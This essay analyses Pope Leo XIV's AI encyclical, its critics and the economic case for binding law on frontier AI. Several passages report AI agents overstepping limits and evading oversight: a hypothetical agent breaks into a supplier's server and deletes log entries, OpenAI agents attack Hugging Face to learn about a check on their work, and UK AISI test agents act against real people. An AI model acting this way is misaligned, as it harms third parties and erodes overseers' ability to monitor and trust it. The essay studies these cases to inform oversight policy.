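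Christopher Hale, a political consultant who writes a newsletter about Leo, said the address mostly repeated the encyclical. He said encyclicals usually reach people through such addresses: "No one reads a 200-page encyclical" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He also thought religious language could bring a left-wing criticism of the technology industry into the American mainstream.

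Catholics hold more than a quarter of the seats in Congress, but they belong to both parties and often vote against popes' wishes, many Democrats on abortion and many Republicans on immigration. Praising a pope also commits a politician to little. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, praised the encyclical, but eight days after its publication Trump signed the June executive order, which expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

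For a developer like Larkspur, the pope is mainly a possible customer and a critic. If Larkspur sold a chatbot to the Governorate, the contract would bring it under the Vatican guidelines. If it sold one to Catholic hospitals, church rules could limit how the hospitals used it. Leo can regulate how his own institutions use AI, but for anything more he needs a government that agrees with him. He could not himself make Larkspur test its model, publish the results, delay the release or report the agent that broke into a supplier's server.

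### Andreessen's mockery and the question of competence

The appeal Andreessen mocked in November 2025 was milder than a call for regulation. Leo XIV wrote his *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the "Builders AI Forum"* (2025) for a meeting in Rome of people developing AI for the Church's mission. He described technological innovation as a possible way of sharing in God's work of creation, and said that every design choice therefore carries ethical weight. He called on builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and to develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life, but did not mention laws or regulators. He posted these lines from the message on X on 7 November.

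Andreessen reposted the pope's post with a picture of a sceptical-looking *GQ* journalist interviewing the actress Sydney Sweeney about a controversial jeans advertisement. X users had been using the picture to ridicule earnest moral concern. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) reports that some Christians took offence, other users simply disliked Andreessen, and his defenders may have outnumbered both. *The Pope Offers Wisdom*, a commentary hostile to Andreessen, adds that he deleted several days of posts. But Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, wrote in *Divine Intervention in AI* that Leo was "asking the right questions about AI".

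A reasonable objection to the pope's involvement is that his influence on AI policy exceeds his knowledge of it. Good policy depends on what models can do, how reliable the tests are and what each rule would cost. Being pope doesn't give Leo that knowledge, and his degree in mathematics helps only a little. Yet many people will support a policy because he does, even though his support doesn't make it more likely to work. If he is wrong, his mistake will spread further than an ordinary commentator's would.

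Readers of the encyclical have found places where this might apply. In paragraph 98 Leo emphasises that people do not fully understand how AI systems work, but in paragraph 99 he says that their power "remains entirely tied to data processing". One commentator in The Pillar's *Live updates* (2026) defended making both claims, suggesting that the Church's view of the human mind indicates how the science will turn out. That defence means an experiment could refute a religious doctrine. In *RTMH*, the AI blogger thezvi was glad that Leo had spoken but saw "flaws and central errors" in the text. Even Spadaro, who admires the encyclical, doubts its comparison of AI to the Tower of Babel, because Babel had one plan and the digital revolution has no single architect.

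Others question the Church's standing to advise anyone on oversight. Bishops in many countries concealed sexual abuse by priests for decades, and in the encyclical Leo asks forgiveness for the Church's long tolerance of slavery. In *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, published by the Jesuit magazine *America*, Hurley (2026) calls the question fair but argues that a close reading shows Leo understands those failures.

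The pope's lack of expertise is a good reason not to defer to him on policy, and Catholic teaching largely accepts this. Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, that the Church "does not presume to settle scientific questions or to replace politics". But how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it is not a technical question, and engineers have no special training in it either. If Leo gets a fact wrong, critics can point it out, as they would with any other author. The Church's record on abuse does even less to discredit his argument. Bishops could hide abuse for so long partly because nobody outside the Church was checking, which supports Leo's case for independent oversight.

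His defenders also point to his independence. Olah said at the launch that the world needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (Fortune, 2026). The Immanent Frame, an academic forum on religion, likewise stresses that the Church "answers to neither shareholders nor states". This praise is awkward because voters cannot remove a pope, and Leo's complaint about the AI companies is that they hold great power and answer to too few people. His independence is a reason to think he is sincere about AI, but he could still be wrong.

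### Whether encyclicals change minds

*Laudato Si'*, Francis's encyclical on climate change, is the closest precedent for Leo's encyclical on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares what Leo is doing for AI with what Francis did for climate change, and researchers measured how Americans responded to Francis.

Maibach, Leiserowitz, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2015), in *The Francis Effect*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in spring 2015, before Pope Francis published his encyclical on the environment, and again that autumn, after he had visited the United States. The share who were worried about global warming rose by 8 percentage points, to 59 per cent, and among Catholics by 11 points, to 64 per cent. Seventeen per cent of all respondents and 35 per cent of Catholics said the pope's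 position had influenced their views, though people are poor judges of what changed their minds. The survey also had no comparison group that had missed the pope's message, so other events of 2015, including preparations for the Paris climate conference, may account for part of the rise.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard, Scheufele and colleagues, 2016) reports a result less favorable to the pope, based on about 2,750 telephone interviews, roughly half from just before the encyclical's release and half from just after. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had heard of the encyclical. Those who had were more politically divided over climate change than those who had not, with liberals more concerned and conservatives less. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical tended to rate the pope as less credible on the subject, which let them keep both their politics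 and their religion. The encyclical may not have caused this division, because people who follow the news closely are more likely to hear about an encyclical and also tend to have firmer political views.

*Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Schuldt, Pearson, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with about 1,200 American adults. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group of them a picture of Francis before asking about climate change. Those who had seen the picture were more inclined to regard climate change as a moral issue. The researchers measured this effect within minutes, so it may not have lasted or affected anyone's vote.

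Francis also depended on his bishops to spread the message, but those in the United States mostly did not spread it. *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change* (Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke, 2021) examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their dioceses between 2014 and 2019. Only 93, less than 1 per cent, mentioned climate change.

Leo may have an easier subject in AI than Francis had in climate change. Francis faced American conservatives whose party had a settled position on climate, whereas Hale told Gioino that opposition to AI data centres comes from both left and right. That could change if Republicans come to associate AI regulation with Leo, whom Trump has publicly called "weak".

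Policy researchers disagree about how much the encyclical has achieved. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Church with tying the national debate to the question of what it means to be human, which American politicians had failed to do. In *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, the international lawyer David Scheffer welcomes the encyclical and finds that it closely echoes established principles of international law. If so, Leo has endorsed norms that governments already profess and often neglect.

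The Brookings commentary *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026), published twelve days before the encyclical, described the likely effect of Leo's words on governments and companies as unclear, but suggested that historians might one day credit him with helping to bring about stronger oversight. On the Brookings podcast in June, Elham Tabassi, who directs the institution's AI initiative, called the encyclical a "north star" that lacks the detail needed for governance or risk management. She did not expect it to drive legislation, and so far it has not done so in Congress. She hoped it would shift an American debate preoccupied with "winning the race" toward what AI will do for people.

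## The pope's argument for legal limits

Leo makes his case for law in paragraphs 104 to 108 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The first two chapters set out Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic and political life, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that Leo turned to AI itself only in paragraph 97. But those chapters contain two principles, the common good and subsidiarity, that Leo needs to go from criticizing companies to making demands of governments.

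### The five premises

Leo starts from the claim that no technology is morally neutral (104). Designers decide what a system will do and which mistakes they will tolerate, and those decisions take effect wherever people use the product. Larkspur, for example, has to decide two things that engineering does not settle: whether its chatbot will discuss suicide with a teenager, and how many harmless questions it may refuse in order to block one harmful one.

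Leo says much the same about automated decisions in paragraph 102, and Mowshowitz objects that the point would apply equally to a telephone, an abacus or a law. Mowshowitz is right that paragraph 104, taken alone, gives no reason to regulate AI more than anything else. The reason has to come from paragraph 98, where Leo says that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, and so understand them only in part. A citizen can read a statute and an engineer can take a telephone apart, but Larkspur could not say exactly why its model helped one customer and refused another.

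Leo's second premise is that someone should be responsible for an AI system at every stage (105). Suppose a city uses Larkspur's model to rank applications for public housing, and the model puts a family with a sick child near the bottom. The clerk says the computer decided, the city says it bought a reputable product, and Larkspur says the city wrote the instructions. Leo also wants the family to be able to challenge the result.

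Mowshowitz says this is impossible for a model or a human mind, and that requiring it amounts to banning such decisions. If Leo means that somebody must explain the computation inside the model, Mowshowitz is right, and Leo practically concedes the point in paragraph 98. But courts hold hospitals liable for surgeons' mistakes without knowing what went on in the surgeon's brain, and American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If Leo means accountability of this kind, paragraph 105 would stop the city from using a model whose rankings it could not justify to the family, which is a real restriction but much narrower than a ban.

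Leo also fears that compassion and mercy disappear when an algorithm selects who is worthy of help (103). Mowshowitz has a good counterexample in American college admissions. He argues that universities hurt poor applicants when they dropped the SAT, a standardised test, in the name of equality, because these applicants do better under a fixed test than under an admissions officer's overall impression. People without connections often benefit from strict rules. The example weakens Leo's preference for human judgment, but it does little to weaken paragraph 105, because an applicant knows her SAT score and can dispute it.

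In paragraph 106, Leo concludes that ethics alone is not enough, because without law, whoever controls the data and the computing power will write and enforce the rules. He therefore asks for strong laws, supervisors independent of the companies, a public that understands the technology, and politicians who accept responsibility for governing it. He returned to the point on 28 August, telling an international institute of public administration that AI tools were concentrated in the hands of major economic and technological players and that the state "struggles to regulate" them (*Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, 2026).

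Leo argues that companies cannot solve the problem through alignment, the work of making a model act on human values and intentions, if a small group decides what counts as moral, since that group's outlook would become the "invisible infrastructure" of the system (107). His objection would apply even if the group had excellent values. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, which lets outsiders discuss the companies' choices but gives them no power to change those choices.

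Leo wants to subject those choices to "shared standards of social justice", but he assumes more agreement than exists. Elsewhere in the encyclical he calls abortion and euthanasia gravely wrong. Many of the voters who would take part in a public debate about a chatbot's values disagree with him, and if they won, the model would answer questions about abortion in a way he could not accept. He may think public control is worth that result. The encyclical gives no procedure for such cases, which are the ones that worry Sacks when he predicts that regulators will end up policing opinions.

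The fifth premise is that AI amplifies the power of those who already have it (108). Mowshowitz asks for evidence, especially beyond the short term, and points out that global inequality has been falling for a long time. The premise is easier to defend if it is about control rather than wealth. A farmer with a cheap phone may get nearly the same medical advice from a model as a banker does, but both depend on a handful of companies that can alter the model overnight. That dependence is enough to support Leo's argument for oversight. To justify acting against AI monopolies, as he wishes to in the next paragraph, he needs the stronger claim that the rich will pull further ahead, and he does little to establish it.

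Even if all five premises are true, they show only that people outside the companies should have a say in how AI develops. To justify legislation, Leo must also hold that governments would use the power tolerably well. He says that the state has a duty to organise society for the common good and to plan for the long term (63), but Sacks's objection is about what governments would actually do.

### Subsidiarity and the technology companies

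In Catholic teaching, the common good means the social conditions that let people reach their fulfilment, as groups and as individuals. Leo applies it to AI through an old Church doctrine that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, so people may own things privately but must use them with the needs of others in view. In paragraph 67 he extends the doctrine to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. On this view, Larkspur may own its model but may not disregard the people the model harms. Mowshowitz thinks the doctrine comes close to justifying the seizure of property. However, Leo affirms private property, and most democracies already limit what owners may do with land or medicines.

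Subsidiarity is the principle that higher authorities should support lower ones, such as families and local bodies, rather than replace them. Pius XI set it out in 1931, when Mussolini's government was trying to absorb Italy's Catholic youth groups. Popes have usually seen the state as the higher authority most likely to overreach, and Catholics often cite the principle against government. In paragraph 71 Leo applies it to technology companies, which he treats as the highest level now because they set the terms on which families, schools and even governments use digital systems. In paragraph 72 he uses it to call for government action, asking states to protect local participation and to keep technology from falling under purely private control.

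This step is unusual, and it does not fit every case. A state can tax and imprison people who never chose it, whereas a customer who dislikes Larkspur's chatbot can switch to another. But many of the people AI affects are not customers. The family that applied for public housing did not choose the model that ranked it and could not have opted out. Leo's argument is stronger for people in that position than for someone choosing between chatbots.

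Catholics who distrust big government can still argue against Leo from subsidiarity, the principle that higher bodies should leave alone what lower ones can manage. On this view, parents can decide about chatbots, hospitals about diagnostic software and professional associations about standards, and a regulator in Brussels or Washington would supplant them all. Leo answered in August, telling Catholic legislators that oversight could be local, national and international, without saying which level should do what.

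Subsidiarity supports central rules for developers and local rules for most uses. A parent can keep a chatbot away from a child, but no parent, school board or small country can test whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon. Larkspur's agent broke into the server of a supplier that had no way to inspect Larkspur's test environment beforehand. A central authority supports lower bodies by doing the testing and inspection they cannot. It would overreach if it also told hospitals which approved model to buy, or teachers how to use one in class.

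Open-weight models allow local control of AI, because a school or a diocese can run and alter its own model without asking anyone's permission. A government that wanted to ban them would therefore owe a believer in subsidiarity a strong justification. The investors would welcome that conclusion, but subsidiarity also makes it harder to defend the single national framework that Sacks wants. California already regulates frontier developers, and the framework would end that role. Sacks would have to show that the states regulate badly, or that fifty sets of rules create problems no single state can fix.

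### What Leo means by "disarming" AI

Leo uses the word "disarm", which newspapers quoted widely, to mean freeing AI from the mentality of armed competition, outside the military as well as within it (paragraph 110). He objects to the race for better algorithms and larger datasets, to the idea that technical power gives its owners a right to decide for others, and to technology that dominates people. At the launch he said he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences, according to *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He compared disarming AI with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, and said that AI must stop being "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

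Leo's nuclear comparison is weaker than it first appears. Governments can count warheads and send inspectors to watch them being dismantled, but they cannot do this with a mentality, and a model that speeds up a rival's weapons programme may also be designing a vaccine. A law could put every laboratory under the same duty at the same time, so that none lost customers by being careful. This is probably the most useful practical meaning of "disarming", but Leo does not spell it out.

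He also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must be at the service of all. In most countries, nobody may build or run a nuclear power station without permission. Nothing else in the speech suggests that Leo wanted AI to be licensed in the same way, which would go much further than California's disclosure law. He then said that disarming was not enough, that "we must build", and that people should not fear AI.

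### Autonomous weapons

Leo is most definite about war. In chapter five he writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He says an identifiable person must be responsible for each potentially lethal decision and must exercise "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The military must design its systems so that investigators can later reconstruct how a decision was made. He adds that speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive for irreversible acts in war. He also asks states to restrain the technological arms race by international agreement.

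Leo XIV argues on moral grounds that judging whether to kill cannot be reduced to calculation, and that AI has no conscience with which to judge (99). His practical reason is that AI makes wars easier to start and blurs the line between attack and defence. At the launch, he said he had received troubling accounts of weapons practically beyond human control.

Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that a machine feels no fear or anger and might one day kill fewer civilians by mistake than a frightened soldier. They could be right, but Leo's argument is about who can be held responsible, and it does not depend on error rates. If a soldier shoots a family at a checkpoint, a court can try the soldier and perhaps the officer who gave the order. If software picked the target and nobody approved the shot, there may be no one to try. This part of his case would hold even if he were wrong about whether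 AI can have a mind, because a court would still have no sensible way to punish the AI.

Human control is hard to define for weapons that must react faster than a person can. Warships, for example, carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Leo could presumably allow this, since shooting at a missile kills nobody, but the same gun might mistake an airliner for a missile. He does not say whether an officer who switches on the automatic mode has exercised "effective" control over everything the gun does in the next hour, but a treaty would have to settle that question.

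None of the laws now in force on frontier AI would impose the limits Leo proposes on military use, the subject on which he comes closest to a draft law. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, and the Californian and Chinese rules do not govern armies either.

### What the law would have to contain

Except on war, Leo gives legislators goals and lets them decide how to meet them. Several of his requests appear in chapter four, on truth, education and work, far from the argument about AI and power.

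| Subject | What Leo asks for | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (chapter five) | A responsible person behind every lethal decision, and records that show how it was made | How much time and information that person must have |
| Accountability (105) | Someone who answers for each stage, and a way to challenge decisions | How developers and their customers divide the blame |
| Oversight (106) | Supervisors independent of the companies | Whether they are officials or private auditors, and whether they can block a release |
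| Values (107) | Open discussion of the ethics built into models | Who takes part, and whether developers must accept the outcome |
| Market power (109) | Monopolies made to serve the common good | Break-ups, price controls, shared data or something else |
| Online platforms (chapter four) | Transparent rules for selecting content, and protection for children | Age limits, and who enforces them |
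| Credit (chapter four) | Decisions that borrowers can understand and contest | How full an explanation must be |
| Work (chapter four) | Policies that protect and create good jobs | How to protect them without keeping obsolete ones |

SB 53 falls short of the oversight Leo asks for, because Larkspur would write the safety framework that the state holds it to. Under the voluntary White House Accord, the companies choose their own auditors. The European Commission comes closer to what Leo describes, since it is independent of Larkspur and can enforce its decisions. None of the three gives the public much say over a model's values.

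Leo neither proposes nor rules out requiring an official licence for each new model, the "FDA for AI" that Sacks attacked on the podcast. Legislators could satisfy most of paragraph 106 with outside audits and liability, but they could also cite it in support of a licensing agency.

Leo's requests about work are the most open to dispute on economic grounds. He wants companies to put jobs ahead of profit and states to steer investment toward the poor, rather than letting markets run and compensating the losers afterwards. Mowshowitz would rather redistribute money, and says that on a large scale Leo's approach would be "economic suicide", citing the labour protections that he believes crippled Europe. The case for regulating frontier models does not depend on this dispute, because someone who thinks Leo is quite wrong about jobs can still want somebody independent to check Larkspur's tests.

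### Whether the encyclical neglects catastrophe

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Leo worries about the lesser dangers. In paragraph 99 Leo states that AI systems "merely imitate" certain functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. He gives little argument for this, and Olah politely disagreed with him at the launch. Mowshowitz thinks Leo is mistaken and that the mistake weakens what follows, because someone who is sure that AI will always be a tool has no reason to ask what happens when it becomes much cleverer than people. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted the Church to consider what humans should do once they are no longer the smartest beings on the planet. He was not asking the pope to grant AI a soul.

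This is a largely fair description of the encyclical. Leo asks for a treaty on the technological arms race, whereas Mowshowitz would have aimed it at frontier AI itself. The difference matters because a treaty on weapons would not cover a laboratory training a dangerous model for commercial use.

Leo can deny that AI has a mind and still take its dangers seriously. Larkspur's agent got into the supplier's server and deleted the log entries, and the harm to the supplier was the same whether or not the agent understood anything. Paragraph 98 is also more cautious than paragraph 99. If even the designers have only a limited understanding of these systems, as Leo says there, then it is hard to justify confidence that the systems will stay under control. Carlo Martinucci, a Catholic whom Mowshowitz quotes and who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, thought readers would focus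 on paragraph 99 and underrate paragraph 98. He also thought they had expected the wrong book, since the encyclical is about Catholic social doctrine in a time that AI is shaping.

Leo has since moved towards his critics. In his speech of 28 August he said that the speed of innovation raised the questions of whether people would be able to control these machines in the future, and whether humankind risked "becoming a victim of its own inventions". The Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress judged in *Papst äußert sich skeptisch zu fundamentalen Risiken der KI* that he was questioning AI more fundamentally than he had in May. He has not revised the laws he asks for to match. A law to prevent a loss of control would have to cover training and internal testing, but the encyclical deals mainly with what happens once people use AI.

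### "Slowing things down"

In paragraph 107 Leo asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. He doesn't say who would slow things down, what would trigger it or how long it could last. Mowshowitz sees this as the language of obstruction, in which every organised group must have its say before anything can happen. He says this delays useful products, which "helps no one". Public hearings on housing illustrate his point, since neighbours can use them to stop a block of flats and the people who would have lived there seldom attend.

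The objection is strongest if Leo means to slow everything, but his wording elsewhere is narrower. In paragraph 106 he defends, "at times", a "slower pace in adopting AI". A hospital that tests a diagnostic model on old scans before using it to advise on patients' care has adopted AI more slowly, and few people would call that obstruction. Such delays can still do harm, since a model that reads scans better than the radiologist could have saved patients during the trial. Regulators of medicines face the same problem and handle it by asking for evidence in proportion to the danger, an approach that Leo's wording allows.

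Slower adoption of AI is a different policy from slower development, and the two became confused in September 2026, when several AI companies, including Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, said that Leo had been talking about a pause long before, and two Catholic specialists in AI told Christian (2026), in *Experts*, that the companies' calls were worth heeding. But the sentence Leo had repeated on 28 August was about adoption, and Kathpress described his idea as a pause for thought in the *use* of AI. Slower adoption, even by every hospital and bank in the world, would not have stopped Larkspur from training its next model on schedule or prevented the agent's escape.

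A legislature could slow development by capping the computing power that companies may use for training, or by requiring them to pass certain tests before they train anything larger. Leo has proposed neither. An encyclical does not have to include draft legislation, and he said at the launch that the Church does not possess "technical answers". But a cap on computing power and a hospital trial have such different drawbacks that a legislator can learn very little about which to choose from general support for "slowing down".

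By then Leo was also at odds with President Trump, who on 14 September had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, on the flight home from France, reporters asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. He said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that the experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He said the concerns were not "fake news", a label he said some had used for financial or other benefit. He added that closing one's eyes and saying a catastrophe would not happen was "probably not the most responsible way" to deal with the risk.

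On the same flight, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he said that the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study to make sure that AI never reached a point where it could "destroy humanity", and that he was "relatively optimistic" about this. Mowshowitz found no statement about catastrophe this plain in the encyclical. Leo wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet, look at what was already happening and act on it, but in the reported remarks he did not ask either government to halt the training of new models. Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Washington the week before and, as ABC News noted, had agreed to explore a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security.

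## The argument for binding law over company promises

The secular case for binding laws on frontier AI comes mostly from economics, and people can accept it even if they reject Leo XIV's beliefs about God and human dignity. Developers do not pay the full cost of the harm their models may cause, outsiders cannot judge for themselves how safe a model is, and a developer that takes more care than its rivals loses business to them. If these claims are true, even well-meaning companies will take too few precautions and will be tempted to break their promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

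### The cost of harm to other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Customers pay Larkspur for its model, but when Larkspur's agent broke into a supplier's server, the supplier had to repair the damage. Larkspur might compensate a supplier it wants to keep, but it could hardly compensate everyone harmed if one of its models helped criminals shut down a country's banks.

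Suppose a developer could run an additional safety test for $50 million, and the test would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The test would reduce society's expected loss by $100 million, twice what it costs. But the developer would bear perhaps a fifth of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, so the test would be worth only $20 million to its owners. They would be $30 million better off without it.

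For society, a $50 million test is worth running if it cuts the chance of this disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points. The developer will run it voluntarily only if the cut is at least 0.25 points. A law requiring the test could help when the cut is between those two figures, but would waste money when it is below 0.05 points. The assumption that the developer bears a fifth of the loss is also generous for a small company. If all of Larkspur's shares are worth $8 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that, and the test is worth at most $8 million to them.

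These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure how much a given test lowers the odds of a disaster. But developers do talk about disasters of this size. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei sells AI and wants to be seen as prudent, and no known incident has come close to his forecast.

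### What outsiders can check

A hospital choosing between Larkspur's model and a rival's can compare price, speed and accuracy, but it cannot tell whether either model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether the $50 million test took place. So it will not pay extra for the test, and a company that skips it can charge the same. Published results help only if buyers can trust them, and companies mostly write up their own results.

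Anthropic is a favourable test case for self-assessment because it publishes long reports on its own risks. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold serves as an early warning, since a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous abilities before anyone outside noticed.

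In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it called a factor above two "plausible". METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that it would have been more informative to say the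 factor was roughly two than to say it was below two.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them, and they attributed roughly 80 per cent of the recent increase to AI. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

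The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the estimates are too rough to distinguish them. Outsiders should worry more that Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured itself against it and chose which of its doubts to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also revised this threshold, and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, since its previous report. The revisions may have been improvements, but California's SB 53 would allow them even if they were not, as long as the developer published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

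Anthropic's earlier assessments had larger faults. In February it rated the risk from automated research low, based partly on a survey. METR did not think the evidence supported that rating. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) argues that people answer such surveys inaccurately, and that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed at the time, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

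Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drew a kinder conclusion. He pointed out that Anthropic did not have to reveal much of this, and said its report moderately improved his opinion of the company overall, provided that it was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting its lapses. But a company that does so can look worse than one that keeps quiet, and a voluntary system lets each developer choose whether to disclose them.

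Outside reviewers help, but they work on the company's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of another part of the report, though Anthropic removed nothing. In the acceleration study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

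Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would be unlikely to make AI safer. But without publication, the public has to trust either the company or an evaluator the company chose to let in. Bank examiners handle a similar problem by reading banks' books in confidence, with a legal right to see them and the power to act on what they find. A legislature could give inspectors the same authority over AI developers. METR did not have that authority, because Anthropic could decline its requests.

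### Rivalry between developers

Larkspur earns about $67 million a month. If it delays its model two months for extra testing while its rivals release theirs, it could forgo $133 million in sales and lose some customers permanently. If every developer waits two months, those customers have no better model to switch to. Each company might prefer that all of them wait, but each earns more by releasing early, whatever the others do. A law that applies to every developer removes most of the disadvantage of waiting, which one company's promise cannot do.

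At the launch of the encyclical, Christopher Olah said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He said that laboratories have to earn money, keep up with the best research and cope with rivalry between states, and that they also face "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". In his view, good intentions did not free anyone from these pressures, so the world needed informed critics outside the laboratories who would say when the laboratories were failing.

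Much of Olah's speech was about other matters. Like Leo, he said that developers grow AI models more than they build them. He said his research team, which studies what happens inside the models, keeps finding "mysterious, even unsettling" things, including internal states that function like joy, fear or grief. He asked the Church to think about the nature of these systems and what it would mean for people to flourish alongside them. He also said that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, and that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with poor countries.

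Olah wanted to hear from outsiders, including governments, but he proposed no law. Fortune describes him as a billionaire, and his wealth depends on a company he was telling people not to trust blindly. Admissions against interest usually deserve some weight, but this one carried little risk because a company that invites criticism tends to look more trustworthy.

By September the heads of the companies were saying that the whole industry had to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned that month and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives, and wrote that developers must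 slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026).

These men could have told their own staff to slow down, but Anthropic released another model, Mythos 5.2, in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted the acceleration METR measured with Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, though most of that acceleration came before the appeal. One would expect the companies to behave this way if the argument about rivalry is right, but also if their executives want competitors to slow down.

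Companies sometimes act alone. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei calls this imitation a "race to the top". It works best for measures that cost little or improve a company's reputation. Holding back a finished model is expensive, and Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has wavered on whether slowing down alone is worthwhile.

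On the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and include the power to block unsafe ones. Such a law would be a form of licensing and would go well beyond SB 53. In November Amodei wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Palihapitiya had already dismissed the September essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

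### Evidence that the danger is real

The case for a law also depends on frontier models being dangerous, and by the summer of 2026 some had broken into strangers' computers. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three outside investigators, two of them from METR, then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran.

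Government testers have also had an accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, reported in August that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute suspended its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and introduced live monitoring, before resuming most of its work around the start of October. The incident gives little reason to think that officials are more careful than companies, but the institute could stop for several weeks without losing customers, which a company might not be able to do.

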